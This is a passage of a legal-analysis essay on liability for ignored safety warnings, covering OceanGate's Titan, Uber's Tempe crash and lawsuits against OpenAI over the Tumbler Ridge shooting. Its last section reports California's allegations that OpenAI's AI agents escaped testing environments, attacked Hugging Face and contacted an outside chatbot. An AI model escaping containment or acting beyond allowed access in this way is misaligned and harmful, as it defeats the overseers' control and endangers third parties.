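The director of engineering had good reason to refuse. In April 2019, Rush took three people down to 3,760 metres. One of them, who owned and piloted another submersible, heard noises like gunshots from the hull and emailed Rush that they suggested a defect. The director told Rush that the hull was flexing too much and that its sensors indicated possible structural problems. Because he refused, Rush scheduled more test dives, and on 29 May a pilot inspecting the hull found a crack about four feet long.

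OceanGate fired the director of engineering on 26 July. According to him, Rush said that two board members wanted somebody to take the blame, and that "it's not going to be me".

His refusal had more effect than Lochridge's report because Rush wanted his approval before the expedition, not because the refusal was better evidence. Lochridge could only recommend that nobody dive. A written warning gives its author more leverage if the company also needs the author's signature.

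OceanGate did not tell its customers about the crack. It blamed the cancellation on the support ship, which had in fact pulled out. A former intern said employees were told to keep the crack secret. OceanGate eventually scrapped the hull and built another, also from carbon fibre.

In 2022 a contractor complained about Titan's navigation system and passed on customers' reports of a loud bang during Dive 80 that July. A director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract ended. By then employees feared that speaking up would damage their careers at OceanGate and elsewhere in the industry. The last director of engineering left in early 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much.

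Rush did not replace him before that year's dives. The investigators inferred that he wanted to make sure nobody could block the expedition. Money may also explain the vacancy, since OceanGate was asking employees to go without pay for a while. The people who remained in 2023 were mostly contractors, customers and junior staff who were in no position to challenge Rush.

It is hard to measure how many warnings the dismissals prevented, because warnings that were never given leave no record. Investigators did find that OceanGate had logged only 12 incident reports, none of which it could produce. People kept objecting after Lochridge left, but later employees mostly objected in conversation, as far as the Coast Guard's account shows. Each new objector also had fewer experienced colleagues to back them up.

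### The offence that Rush might have faced

On 18 June 2023, Titan's second hull imploded on the way to the *Titanic*, killing Rush and his four passengers. The U.S. Coast Guard published its findings in August 2025. Jason Neubauer, who chaired its Marine Board of Investigation, said the deaths had been preventable. The board listed eight primary causes, most of them failures of design, testing and maintenance. One was the company's use of firings and threats of firing to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board also faulted the company's engineering process in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

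If Rush had survived, the Marine Board would have recommended that the head of the Coast Guard refer his case to the Justice Department, which would have decided whether to prosecute. The board had in mind the seaman's manslaughter statute, section 1115 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2010). Hilder Law (2019), a law firm, divides the people the statute covers into three groups.

| Who can be liable for a death | What they must have done |
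| --- | --- |
| Captains, engineers, pilots and others employed on the vessel | Misconduct, negligence or inattention to their duties |
| Owners, charterers, inspectors and other public officers | Fraud, neglect, connivance, misconduct or a violation of law |
| Executive officers in charge of the vessel, when a corporation owns or charters it | Knowingly and willfully caused or allowed such fraud, neglect or other wrongdoing |

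The maximum sentence is ten years for all three groups, according to FindLaw's *Misconduct or neglect of ship officers* (2024).

Rush belonged to the first group as Titan's pilot and to the third as the chief executive of the company that chartered it. The board mentioned both roles but concluded only that he had "exhibited negligence", which is probably enough to convict a pilot. Marine Link, a trade publication, describes the standard for a vessel's officers and crew as simple negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness or the *Model Penal Code*'s stricter version of negligence. Marine Link also notes that prosecutors face a higher burden with executives on shore.

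So prosecutors could have built a case against Rush without proving that anyone had warned him. OceanGate had never properly analysed how many dives the hull could survive. It left Titan uncovered in a Canadian parking lot for most of a winter, although the storage company had offered a cover for $1,750. Lochridge's report would still have helped to show what a careful operator would have done.

The report would also have been weaker evidence of what Rush knew in 2023 than it first appears, because Lochridge had inspected the first hull, which OceanGate later scrapped and replaced with one from another manufacturer. His general concern about fatigue still applied to the new hull, but the sensor readings after Dive 80 were more direct evidence, because they showed a clear change in that hull's behaviour. The board concluded that OceanGate had failed to review the readings, misunderstood them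 or willfully ignored them. A pilot could be negligent in any of these cases, but only willfully ignoring the readings would clearly meet the standard for executives.

Rush's knowledge would have mattered much more if he had sent someone else down. During a shallow test dive in May 2021, the pilot reported a fault in the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air and asked to surface. Rush at first refused. If people had died, prosecutors would probably have had to charge him as an executive and prove that he acted knowingly and willfully. If the hull had failed on a dive that someone else piloted, Lochridge's report, the recorded meeting and the termination letter would have been central evidence.

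They might also have supported an argument for willful blindness, since OceanGate had not carried out the inspection Lochridge asked for. But Rush kept diving in Titan himself, which suggests he did not think a serious defect was highly probable.

### Why the threat of prosecution was unlikely to stop Rush

If Titan's hull failed at depth with Rush inside, he would die at once and could not be prosecuted, so a better record of warnings could not increase his expected punishment for that accident. He might still have been prosecuted for an accident on a dive he did not join, or for one he survived, such as a fire near the surface. But hull failure was the danger that worried Lochridge most, and Rush dived even though he risked death, which is a worse penalty than ten years in prison.

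Rush probably thought the danger was very small. In December 2018 he took Titan to 3,939 metres alone. The Marine Board blamed overconfidence for his later decisions to keep diving. He often told people that the sensors in the hull would warn him in time if the hull began to fail. An engineer from the University of Washington laboratory that had worked with OceanGate testified that the sensor system could help decide whether the hull was fit for another dive, but was not designed to predict a catastrophic failure during one.

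In the invented example, an executive who estimated the chance of harm at one in a thousand would choose the fix only if the penalty were more than thirty times as large. For Rush, the fix might have meant cancelling the expeditions that kept the company in business.

It is also possible that Rush saw the danger and accepted it. On a dive to the *Titanic* in July 2021, the motors for releasing Titan's weights failed, and the mission director repeatedly told him to drop the whole weight tray and surface. Rush had no spare tray and did not want to disrupt later dives. He proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours, until the emergency weights came loose by themselves, and changed his mind only after the crew released some weights without losing the tray.

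Whether Rush saw the danger would matter in court, but prosecution is a weak deterrent either way. An executive who sees no serious danger doesn't expect an accident, and one who sees the danger and boards the vessel anyway has already accepted a risk to his own life.

Rush did respond to some legal threats, but they seem to have made him more secretive rather than more careful. According to the director of engineering whom he fired in 2019, Rush worried about lawsuits and bad publicity after the crack was discovered. OceanGate hid the crack from its customers, and Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks.

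Penalties against the company were similarly limited. The board made no referrals for civil penalties because OceanGate had permanently stopped operating. The company may also have little money left to pay any damages to the family of Paul-Henri Nargeolet, a French explorer who died on the dive. The family sued for more than $50 million and accused OceanGate of gross negligence, according to the Associated Press' *Titan sub disaster was caused by weak safety and oversight* (2025).

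Prosecution might have been a stronger threat to Rush's colleagues, who had less reason to share his faith in the design. The chief operating officer, for example, attended the 2018 meeting with Lochridge. But the part of the statute that covers executives applies only to those who actually control a vessel's operation, equipment or navigation. Rush made almost all decisions about these at OceanGate himself, and he was the only person the board identified as a possible defendant.

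## Uber: an email sent days before a fatal self-driving crash

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Five days earlier, a manager had emailed the head of the unit to say that the testing was unsafe. The unit had more than 1,000 employees, and no executive there was as obvious to prosecute as Rush at OceanGate, where almost every decision led back to him. The only person convicted over the death was the backup driver, who was paid by the hour.

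### What Miller wrote

On Tuesday 13 March, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the unit, sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software. The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December. Corbett (2018) reports in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that the site checked the email's claims with current and former Uber employees.

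Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the backup drivers or the technology. BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* quotes his claim that a car had suffered damage nearly every other day in February. One car had driven along a pavement for several metres, and another had avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. He complained that managers left the records of such incidents unread for days or weeks.

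He also wrote that several drivers lacked proper vetting or training, and that Uber kept people on after repeated mistakes. According to Smart Cities Dive, he said drivers had to take control from the software every one to three miles.

Miller wanted Uber to put two people in every car again, stop testing after any accident, and review even minor incidents immediately. He also recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%. An 85% cut in Tempe, where Uber kept 40 test cars, would have left six.

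Uber's records suggest fewer collisions than Miller described. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on the Tempe crash, counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents over about 18 months, or roughly two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. The NTSB counted only cars in self-driving mode, so Miller may have included scrapes with a person driving. The records may also have been incomplete. Either way, a defence lawyer could have used the difference to argue that Miller was exaggerating.

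### Uber's response

The only reply Miller received was an assurance from his own manager, according to The Verge (2018). Uber had ignored an earlier incident report he filed, according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018).

He was also in a weak position to follow up. Gizmodo reports that he sent the email just before he left for another job, and the BBC describes him as the operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks, not its cars. Because he was leaving, Uber could hardly punish him for the email, but he would not be there to ask what anyone had done about it.

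When the email became public, Uber told The Information that its team was focused on returning to the road safely and that its safety review after the crash had included Miller's concerns. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that the company later adopted many of his recommendations and that Meyhofer kept his job. By the time testing resumed on 20 December 2018, Uber had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away. It also let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

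### The crash

On the night of Sunday 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 45 miles per hour. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

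The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid violent stops over false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations.

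All this left the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, as the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it 23 times in the last three minutes, looking up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

### The charging decisions and the settlement

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, agreed to review the case "for a charging decision only". On 4 March 2019 she wrote to her counterpart in Maricopa that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but she did not explain why (Polk, 2019).

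Polk did recommend further investigation of Vasquez, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). Polk returned the case to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, according to Shepardson's *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation, according to the *Arizona State Law Journal* article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

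Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The settlement probably came too early for discovery, which might have shown who read Miller's email and what they said about it. The public learned of the email only because somebody leaked it. The leak came about three months before Polk's decision, so she could have known of the email, but it is unclear whether it was among the evidence she reviewed.

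### Whether five days was enough time

The recipients of Miller's email had three full working days before the weekend of the crash. That was enough time to stop testing, since Uber took its self-driving cars off public roads at all its test sites the day after Herzberg died. Restoring the second operator might have taken longer, although Uber had begun to phase out that role only the previous autumn.

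A charge based on recklessness, though, required more than proof that a recipient could have acted. Five days of silence could mean that an executive consciously decided to go on testing, had not yet read the email, or planned to discuss it the following week. By contrast, Rush had Lochridge's report for more than five years before the fatal dive, and Blankenship had the Ross memo for nine months.

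The short interval between Miller's email and the crash is a good explanation for why there is no proof that anyone chose to ignore him, but it doesn't adequately explain the lack of action. His earlier incident report might have helped prosecutors if it described the same dangers and reached the same people.

### Whether Miller warned about what killed Herzberg

To convict an executive of homicide, a prosecutor must prove that her conduct caused the death. The prosecutor must show that the victim would have lived if the executive had acted properly, and that the death was connected closely enough to the danger she disregarded. Under section 2.03 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person recklessly causes a result outside the risk she knew about only if it involves the same kind of harm and is not too remote or accidental.

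If an engineer sends an executive a memo about a cracked boiler valve, and a worker then dies because the ladder beside the boiler collapses, the memo may show that the executive was careless about maintenance, but not that she knew about the ladder. Miller's email was more closely related to the cause of Herzberg's death than that memo would be to the worker's, but only in some respects.

| What Miller warned about | What the NTSB found | Match with the crash |
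| --- | --- | --- |
| Each car had only one operator | Removing the second operator took away a safeguard and gave the remaining one more to do | Close |
| Uber tolerated drivers' repeated mistakes | Uber rarely checked its cabin videos, and poor oversight of drivers contributed to the crash | Close |
| Drivers lacked vetting and training | Vasquez had completed the training, and her experience and knowledge of the system were not factors | None |
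| The technology caused accidents | The software could not predict Herzberg's path, and its design limited emergency braking | Partial |

The evidence supports Miller on the supervision of drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed only nine. Its disciplinary rules, as described in NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, made handling a phone while operating a test car grounds for termination. The investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

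It is harder to show that following Miller's advice would have saved Herzberg. A second operator might have spotted her, but that person's job included recording events on a laptop. A colleague's presence would more likely have helped by keeping Vasquez from watching television. This is plausible, but a jury would have to believe it beyond reasonable doubt.

The defence could also argue that Vasquez's own misconduct broke the link between Uber's management and the death. That argument is weaker than usual because misbehaviour by drivers was one of the dangers Miller had described. The defence would have a stronger case on the software, because none of the passages the BBC quotes mentions the delayed braking or the disabled Volvo system, and a general complaint about the technology does little to show that an executive knew about either.

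The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of drivers as contributing factors. Motor Authority, citing the TV station Fox 10, reports that prosecutors decided against more serious charges because the NTSB had mainly blamed Vasquez's failure to watch the road. If that is right, causation influenced the later decisions. The NTSB's findings cannot explain Polk's decision, because the NTSB adopted them eight months after her letter.

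### Who chose to continue testing

The official record does not identify an executive who considered Miller's warning and overrode it. There is no known recording like Rush's or Blankenship's, and no known reply from Meyhofer to show that he had read the email.

The earlier decision to use a single operator is just as hard to attribute to one person. Uber told investigators that the decision was operational, that a new tablet made it possible by simplifying the recording of events, and that it let the company run more test cars. The NTSB does not say who made the decision, but it came about five months before Miller's email, so the email cannot prove what that person knew at the time. At most it could show that its recipients later knew of the danger and left the policy in place.

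Responsibility for safety was also unclear. The unit had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. Each of the email's seven recipients may have assumed that someone else would respond, though this is a guess. The lack of a documented decision would have been a serious problem for a prosecutor. Interviews under oath or a search of the unit's email might have supplied the missing evidence.

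### Whether prosecutors were reluctant

There is some reason to suspect that prosecutors were reluctant to charge Uber or its executives. Maricopa County had a past relationship with Uber, and Polk gave no reasons that outsiders could check. Her letter cleared "the Uber corporation" and sent the case back to Maricopa because that finding removed the county's conflict of interest, according to GearBrain's *Uber not criminally liable for self-driving car death, say Arizona prosecutors*. Charging an Uber executive afterwards might have revived the conflict, which would have given Maricopa's prosecutors a practical reason to focus on Vasquez.

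None of this shows that anyone protected Uber. Maricopa County rightly handed over the case when it had a conflict of interest, and Yavapai County had no reported tie to the company. The case against Vasquez was much easier to prove because prosecutors had video of her face and records from the streaming service. Any reluctance by prosecutors to pursue Uber remains conjecture, and weak evidence against any individual executive would explain the same decisions.

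The state's rules are a better-documented explanation. Blankenship was convicted of conspiring to break mine safety standards, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he caused any deaths. Arizona had almost no comparable standards for self-driving tests. Companies did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. For cars with a person inside, the state required only that companies follow existing laws and have someone able to direct the car if necessary. The federal government's guidance was voluntary. An executive could have ignored all of Miller's recommendations without breaking a rule on testing.

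One charge under general criminal law, endangerment, does not require proof of who caused the death, and prosecutors eventually used it against Vasquez. In Arizona, it means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Miller's email would have been useful evidence against an executive who had read it, but prosecutors would also have needed to show that a danger spread over a whole fleet of test cars was "imminent" for a particular person. That was easier to show for Vasquez, who had been alone at the wheel with her eyes off the road.

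## OpenAI: a staff recommendation to call the police and the lawsuits that followed

No one has identified an Uber executive who read Miller's email and chose to ignore it, but the plaintiffs suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Canada name the people they believe chose to ignore a warning. They allege that OpenAI's staff recommended telling the police about a ChatGPT user eight months before she killed eight people, and that senior people overruled the staff. OpenAI disputes much of this account, and no court has ruled on it.

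### What is agreed and what is alleged

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting that she had opened a second account.

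Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police in 2025 and decided against it. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a public letter in April. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI made the decision.

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
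| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the threat serious enough to report? | Reviewers saw a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police | The case did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police |
| Who decided? | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, and Altman ratified the decision | Lehane was not involved, and the investigators do not report to him |
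| Why? | Executives put OpenAI's public image ahead of safety | Politics and public relations played no part |

The plaintiffs allege the roles of Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but cannot yet prove from first-hand knowledge. The denial came from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who told NPR that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the statement NPR quotes, he does not deny that reviewers recommended a referral, and he does not say who turned it down.

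The evidence that staff made the recommendation is stronger than the evidence about who rejected it. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff were alarmed and wanted the company to intervene. The plaintiffs say two reviewers recommended a referral, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). News reports do not say whether the reviewers did so in writing. If they only spoke up in a meeting, the case would depend much more on what people remember.

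Both accounts could also be partly true. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the province alleges OpenAI's leaders applied a "higher threshold", under which a threat had to be both credible and imminent. A reviewer can think a threat is credible without thinking an attack is near, so the leaders may have accepted the reviewers' assessment and still declined to call the police. The defence can point out that eight months passed before the shooting, though the plaintiffs can reply that the police have the best chance of preventing an attack before it is imminent.

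### From seven lawsuits to 41

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed a civil suit on 9 March. In April the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States. Another thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own suits at the start of September, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The new complaints introduced the allegation about Lehane, who is not a defendant. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

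British Columbia and the local school district also sued later. They want OpenAI and Altman to pay for the emergency response and a replacement school, plus punitive damages. They filed in California, which could lead to bigger payouts than a Canadian court would award, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. By November there were 41 suits.

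OpenAI first tried to move the dispute to Canada. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss and argued that British Columbia was the better place to hear the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs answered on 5 November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They added that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs.

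On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits on their merits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. According to Infobae, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has scheduled a hearing for 17 December on the separate questions of whether the cases belong in British Columbia and whether to grant a request by the publisher of The Wall Street Journal to unseal records. News outlets have not reported a ruling on any of these motions.

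On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Corley will not decide at this stage who rejected the recommendation. If she lets the claims proceed, the plaintiffs can demand OpenAI's internal messages in discovery. Otherwise, those messages may never become public.

OpenAI also wants the full chat history to stay sealed, because releasing it could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district replied that sealing it would hide more than 29,000 messages, and proposed redacting only the sensitive material. The messages from before the account was closed matter most here, because without them nobody outside the case can judge whether the reviewers or their superiors had the better argument.

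### Whether OpenAI had a duty to act

In the United States, a person who learns that a stranger plans to attack someone usually has no legal duty to call the police, even if she is certain the attack will happen. California makes exceptions, mainly for people who helped create the danger or who have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, has argued for a special relationship, citing the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). He says ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. In *Tarasoff*, a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist wrote to the campus police and asked them to detain the patient, but they let him go. The *Tarasoff* plaintiffs said the psychologist's superior then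 asked for the letter back and ordered staff to destroy the copies. The patient killed the woman about two months later.

The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient is seriously dangerous. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) also reports this argument.

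An override of the reviewers' recommendation would only partly help the plaintiffs show that OpenAI had a duty to call the police. California courts consider whether harm was foreseeable when they decide whether to recognise a duty, and the recommendation is good evidence that it was. But foreseeability alone does not create a special relationship. If Corley finds no duty, OpenAI would not be liable for failing to call the police, even if the override were fully documented. This is a gap in the leverage argument, which assumes that an executive who ignores a warning is breaking some rule.

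### How an override matters to the other claims

If OpenAI did have a duty, the plaintiffs' negligence claim depends on whether a reasonable company would have called the police, regardless of what its executives knew. The recommendation would still be useful evidence, because it would show what professional reviewers thought reasonable at the time. Unlike an expert hired after the shooting, they could not be accused of hindsight.

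British Columbia adds that OpenAI could easily have made the report. The company had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed but did not require it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

The plaintiffs must also prove that a call would have prevented the shooting. This may be hard, since nobody knows what the police would have done in the eight months before it. OpenAI says that use of the account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These facts might help show that nobody could have foreseen this particular attack, but they are a weaker defence of the June decision, since many of the messages came later.

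The claim of aiding and abetting requires more, because the plaintiffs must generally show that OpenAI knew of the particular wrong and substantially assisted it. An executive who sincerely decided that no attack was imminent did not know that one was coming, even if she had read the reviewers' opinion. The claim that ChatGPT was a defective product depends much less on what anyone knew, because a product can be defective even if its maker was unaware of the problem. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is an online service that keeps changing, not a product.

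### Punitive damages under section 3294

An override matters most to punitive damages. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows them only if the plaintiff proves oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil claims. Malice means either an intention to injure, or despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. California courts require proof that the defendant knew the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them.

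The reviewers' recommendation could show that OpenAI's leaders were aware of a danger. It is less clear whether it shows that they thought harm was probable, because a "credible" threat may still be unlikely.

Section 3294 also limits when a company owes punitive damages for an employee's malicious conduct. An officer, director or managing agent must have authorised or ratified the conduct, been personally guilty of malice, oppression or fraud, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. It found that a manager in charge of eight shops qualified.

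This rule gives the plaintiffs a strong reason to identify a senior decision-maker. Altman is an officer, and Lehane's position suggests he would count too, so proof that they knowingly rejected the recommendation would meet this part of the test. If Kwon is right that Lehane had no role, the plaintiffs would have to show that another senior person made or approved the decision. That person could rank well below Altman if they set the company's policy on referrals. NPR reports no allegation that Kwon made the decision himself. If a junior manager decided alone, OpenAI might owe ordinary damages but probably not punitive ones.

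Executives therefore have some reason to stay out of such decisions. This could have the same effect as sidelining if a company leaves the choice to a middle manager who knows that executives don't want bad news. It could also do some good. If the allegations are true, giving the reviewers the final say would have led OpenAI to call the police.

### The defence of a reasoned override

An executive's best reply to a claim for punitive damages is that she considered the warning, disagreed with it for good reasons and wrote those reasons down. Somebody has to decide which recommendations to follow, and if overriding a recommendation always proved indifference, reviewers would in effect make all the decisions.

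An invented example shows why an honest executive might overrule her experts. Suppose reviewers recommend calling the police about 500 users a year, five of whom would otherwise attack someone. If the company follows every recommendation, the police investigate 495 harmless people. If it reports only the 50 cases in which an attack looks imminent, and these include three of the five attackers, it reports 47 harmless people and misses two attackers. A careful person could defend either policy, but a jury will hear about one of the two missed attackers and probably nothing about the 448 harmless users the company was right not to report.

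Kwon's account of OpenAI's process resembles this defence. He told NPR that the teams try to apply their standards to "really difficult and complex situations" and to identify signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. But he was describing the process in general, and OpenAI would need a record of the June 2025 decision to defend it.

| What a court would want to know | Record that supports the defence | Record that defeats it |
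| --- | --- | --- |
| When did someone write down the reasons? | In June 2025 | After the shooting |
| Where did the threshold come from? | An existing policy required an imminent threat | Nobody mentioned imminence at the time |
| Did the decision-maker deal with the reviewers' reasons? | She read the chats and explained why she disagreed | She saw a summary that left out the worst messages |
| What did she weigh? | The chance of an attack against the harm of a false report | Bad publicity or political relationships |
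| Did the company treat similar cases alike? | It declined similar cases for the same reason | It reported similar cases to the police |
| What did it do next? | It looked for new accounts by the same user | It closed the account and did nothing more |

Other referrals could therefore become important evidence. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI to a man in Florida who had used ChatGPT to describe violent plans against his former partner. The plaintiffs could ask why his case met the threshold and Van Rootselaar's did not. If he named a victim and she did not, that difference would help OpenAI.

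A good record helps much more against punitive damages than against a negligence claim, because Section 3294 concerns what the decision-maker believed, and a sincere decision can still be negligent. Jurors may also react badly to a company that put such a calculation in writing.

OpenAI's legal department helps set the standards for referrals, so lawyers may have written some of the reasons for the June decision. OpenAI could claim privilege over documents containing those reasons, but it would probably have to waive that privilege to use them, because courts generally do not let a company rely on its lawyers' reasoning while withholding the documents that contain it.

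Altman's apology adds little to either side's case on state of mind, because it shows that he regretted the outcome but not what anyone believed eight months before the shooting.

### What the recommendation could achieve in 2025

If the plaintiffs' account is right, the reviewers had little leverage in June 2025. OpenAI's duty to warn was doubtful, and under its privacy policy it could choose whether to report a user. An executive worried about lawsuits could just as easily have feared one from a user OpenAI had wrongly reported. The company strengthened its commitment to notify the authorities only after the shooting, when the Canadian government was demanding changes.

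The lawsuits may change this calculation at other AI companies. A company that fears being sued over a rejected recommendation could follow more recommendations, or it could have reviewers apply a checklist and close accounts without saying whether to call the police. The second approach would leave less evidence against the company after an attack, but its executives would also hear less about dangerous users. A jury in a negligence case could still find that the company should have looked harder at an account its own systems had flagged.

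News coverage does not suggest that OpenAI punished the reviewers, though other former employees say they were dismissed after raising concerns. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that incidents like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. If the law required such reports, an executive who overruled a reviewer in a case that met the legal standard would be breaking a specific rule, much as Blankenship did with mine safety.

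### California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state bases its claim that OpenAI acted knowingly mostly on technical evidence.

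According to the complaint's introduction, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, but removed their protections during testing anyway. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the testing environment. Ignoring a sign may be reckless, while missing one is negligent at worst. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it.

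The introduction quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but they were talking about the pace of AI development in general, not objecting to this test. Neither the introduction nor the press coverage of the rest describes an employee being overruled after telling a superior that the testing environment was unsafe.

That may be because the state has seen few internal documents. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Staff objections may still come out in discovery, or there may have been none.

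The most detailed allegation about a known problem is that in a later incident, on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. An automated alert is even weaker evidence of what an executive knew than a message to a group mailbox. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those incidents public. Those admissions would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that later incidents surprised it.

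California does not have to prove that an executive overrode a warning. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and generally does not require proof of intent. But judges consider willfulness, among other factors, when setting the penalty, so evidence that an executive rejected an internal objection could still increase it.

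California's lawsuit might not add much to OpenAI's costs. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation, the total would be $400,000. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger total, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction that restricted testing would probably worry the company more than the fines. The state has not named any executive as a defendant, although it has reserved places for up to 100 unnamed defendants.

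OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Florida's criminal investigation

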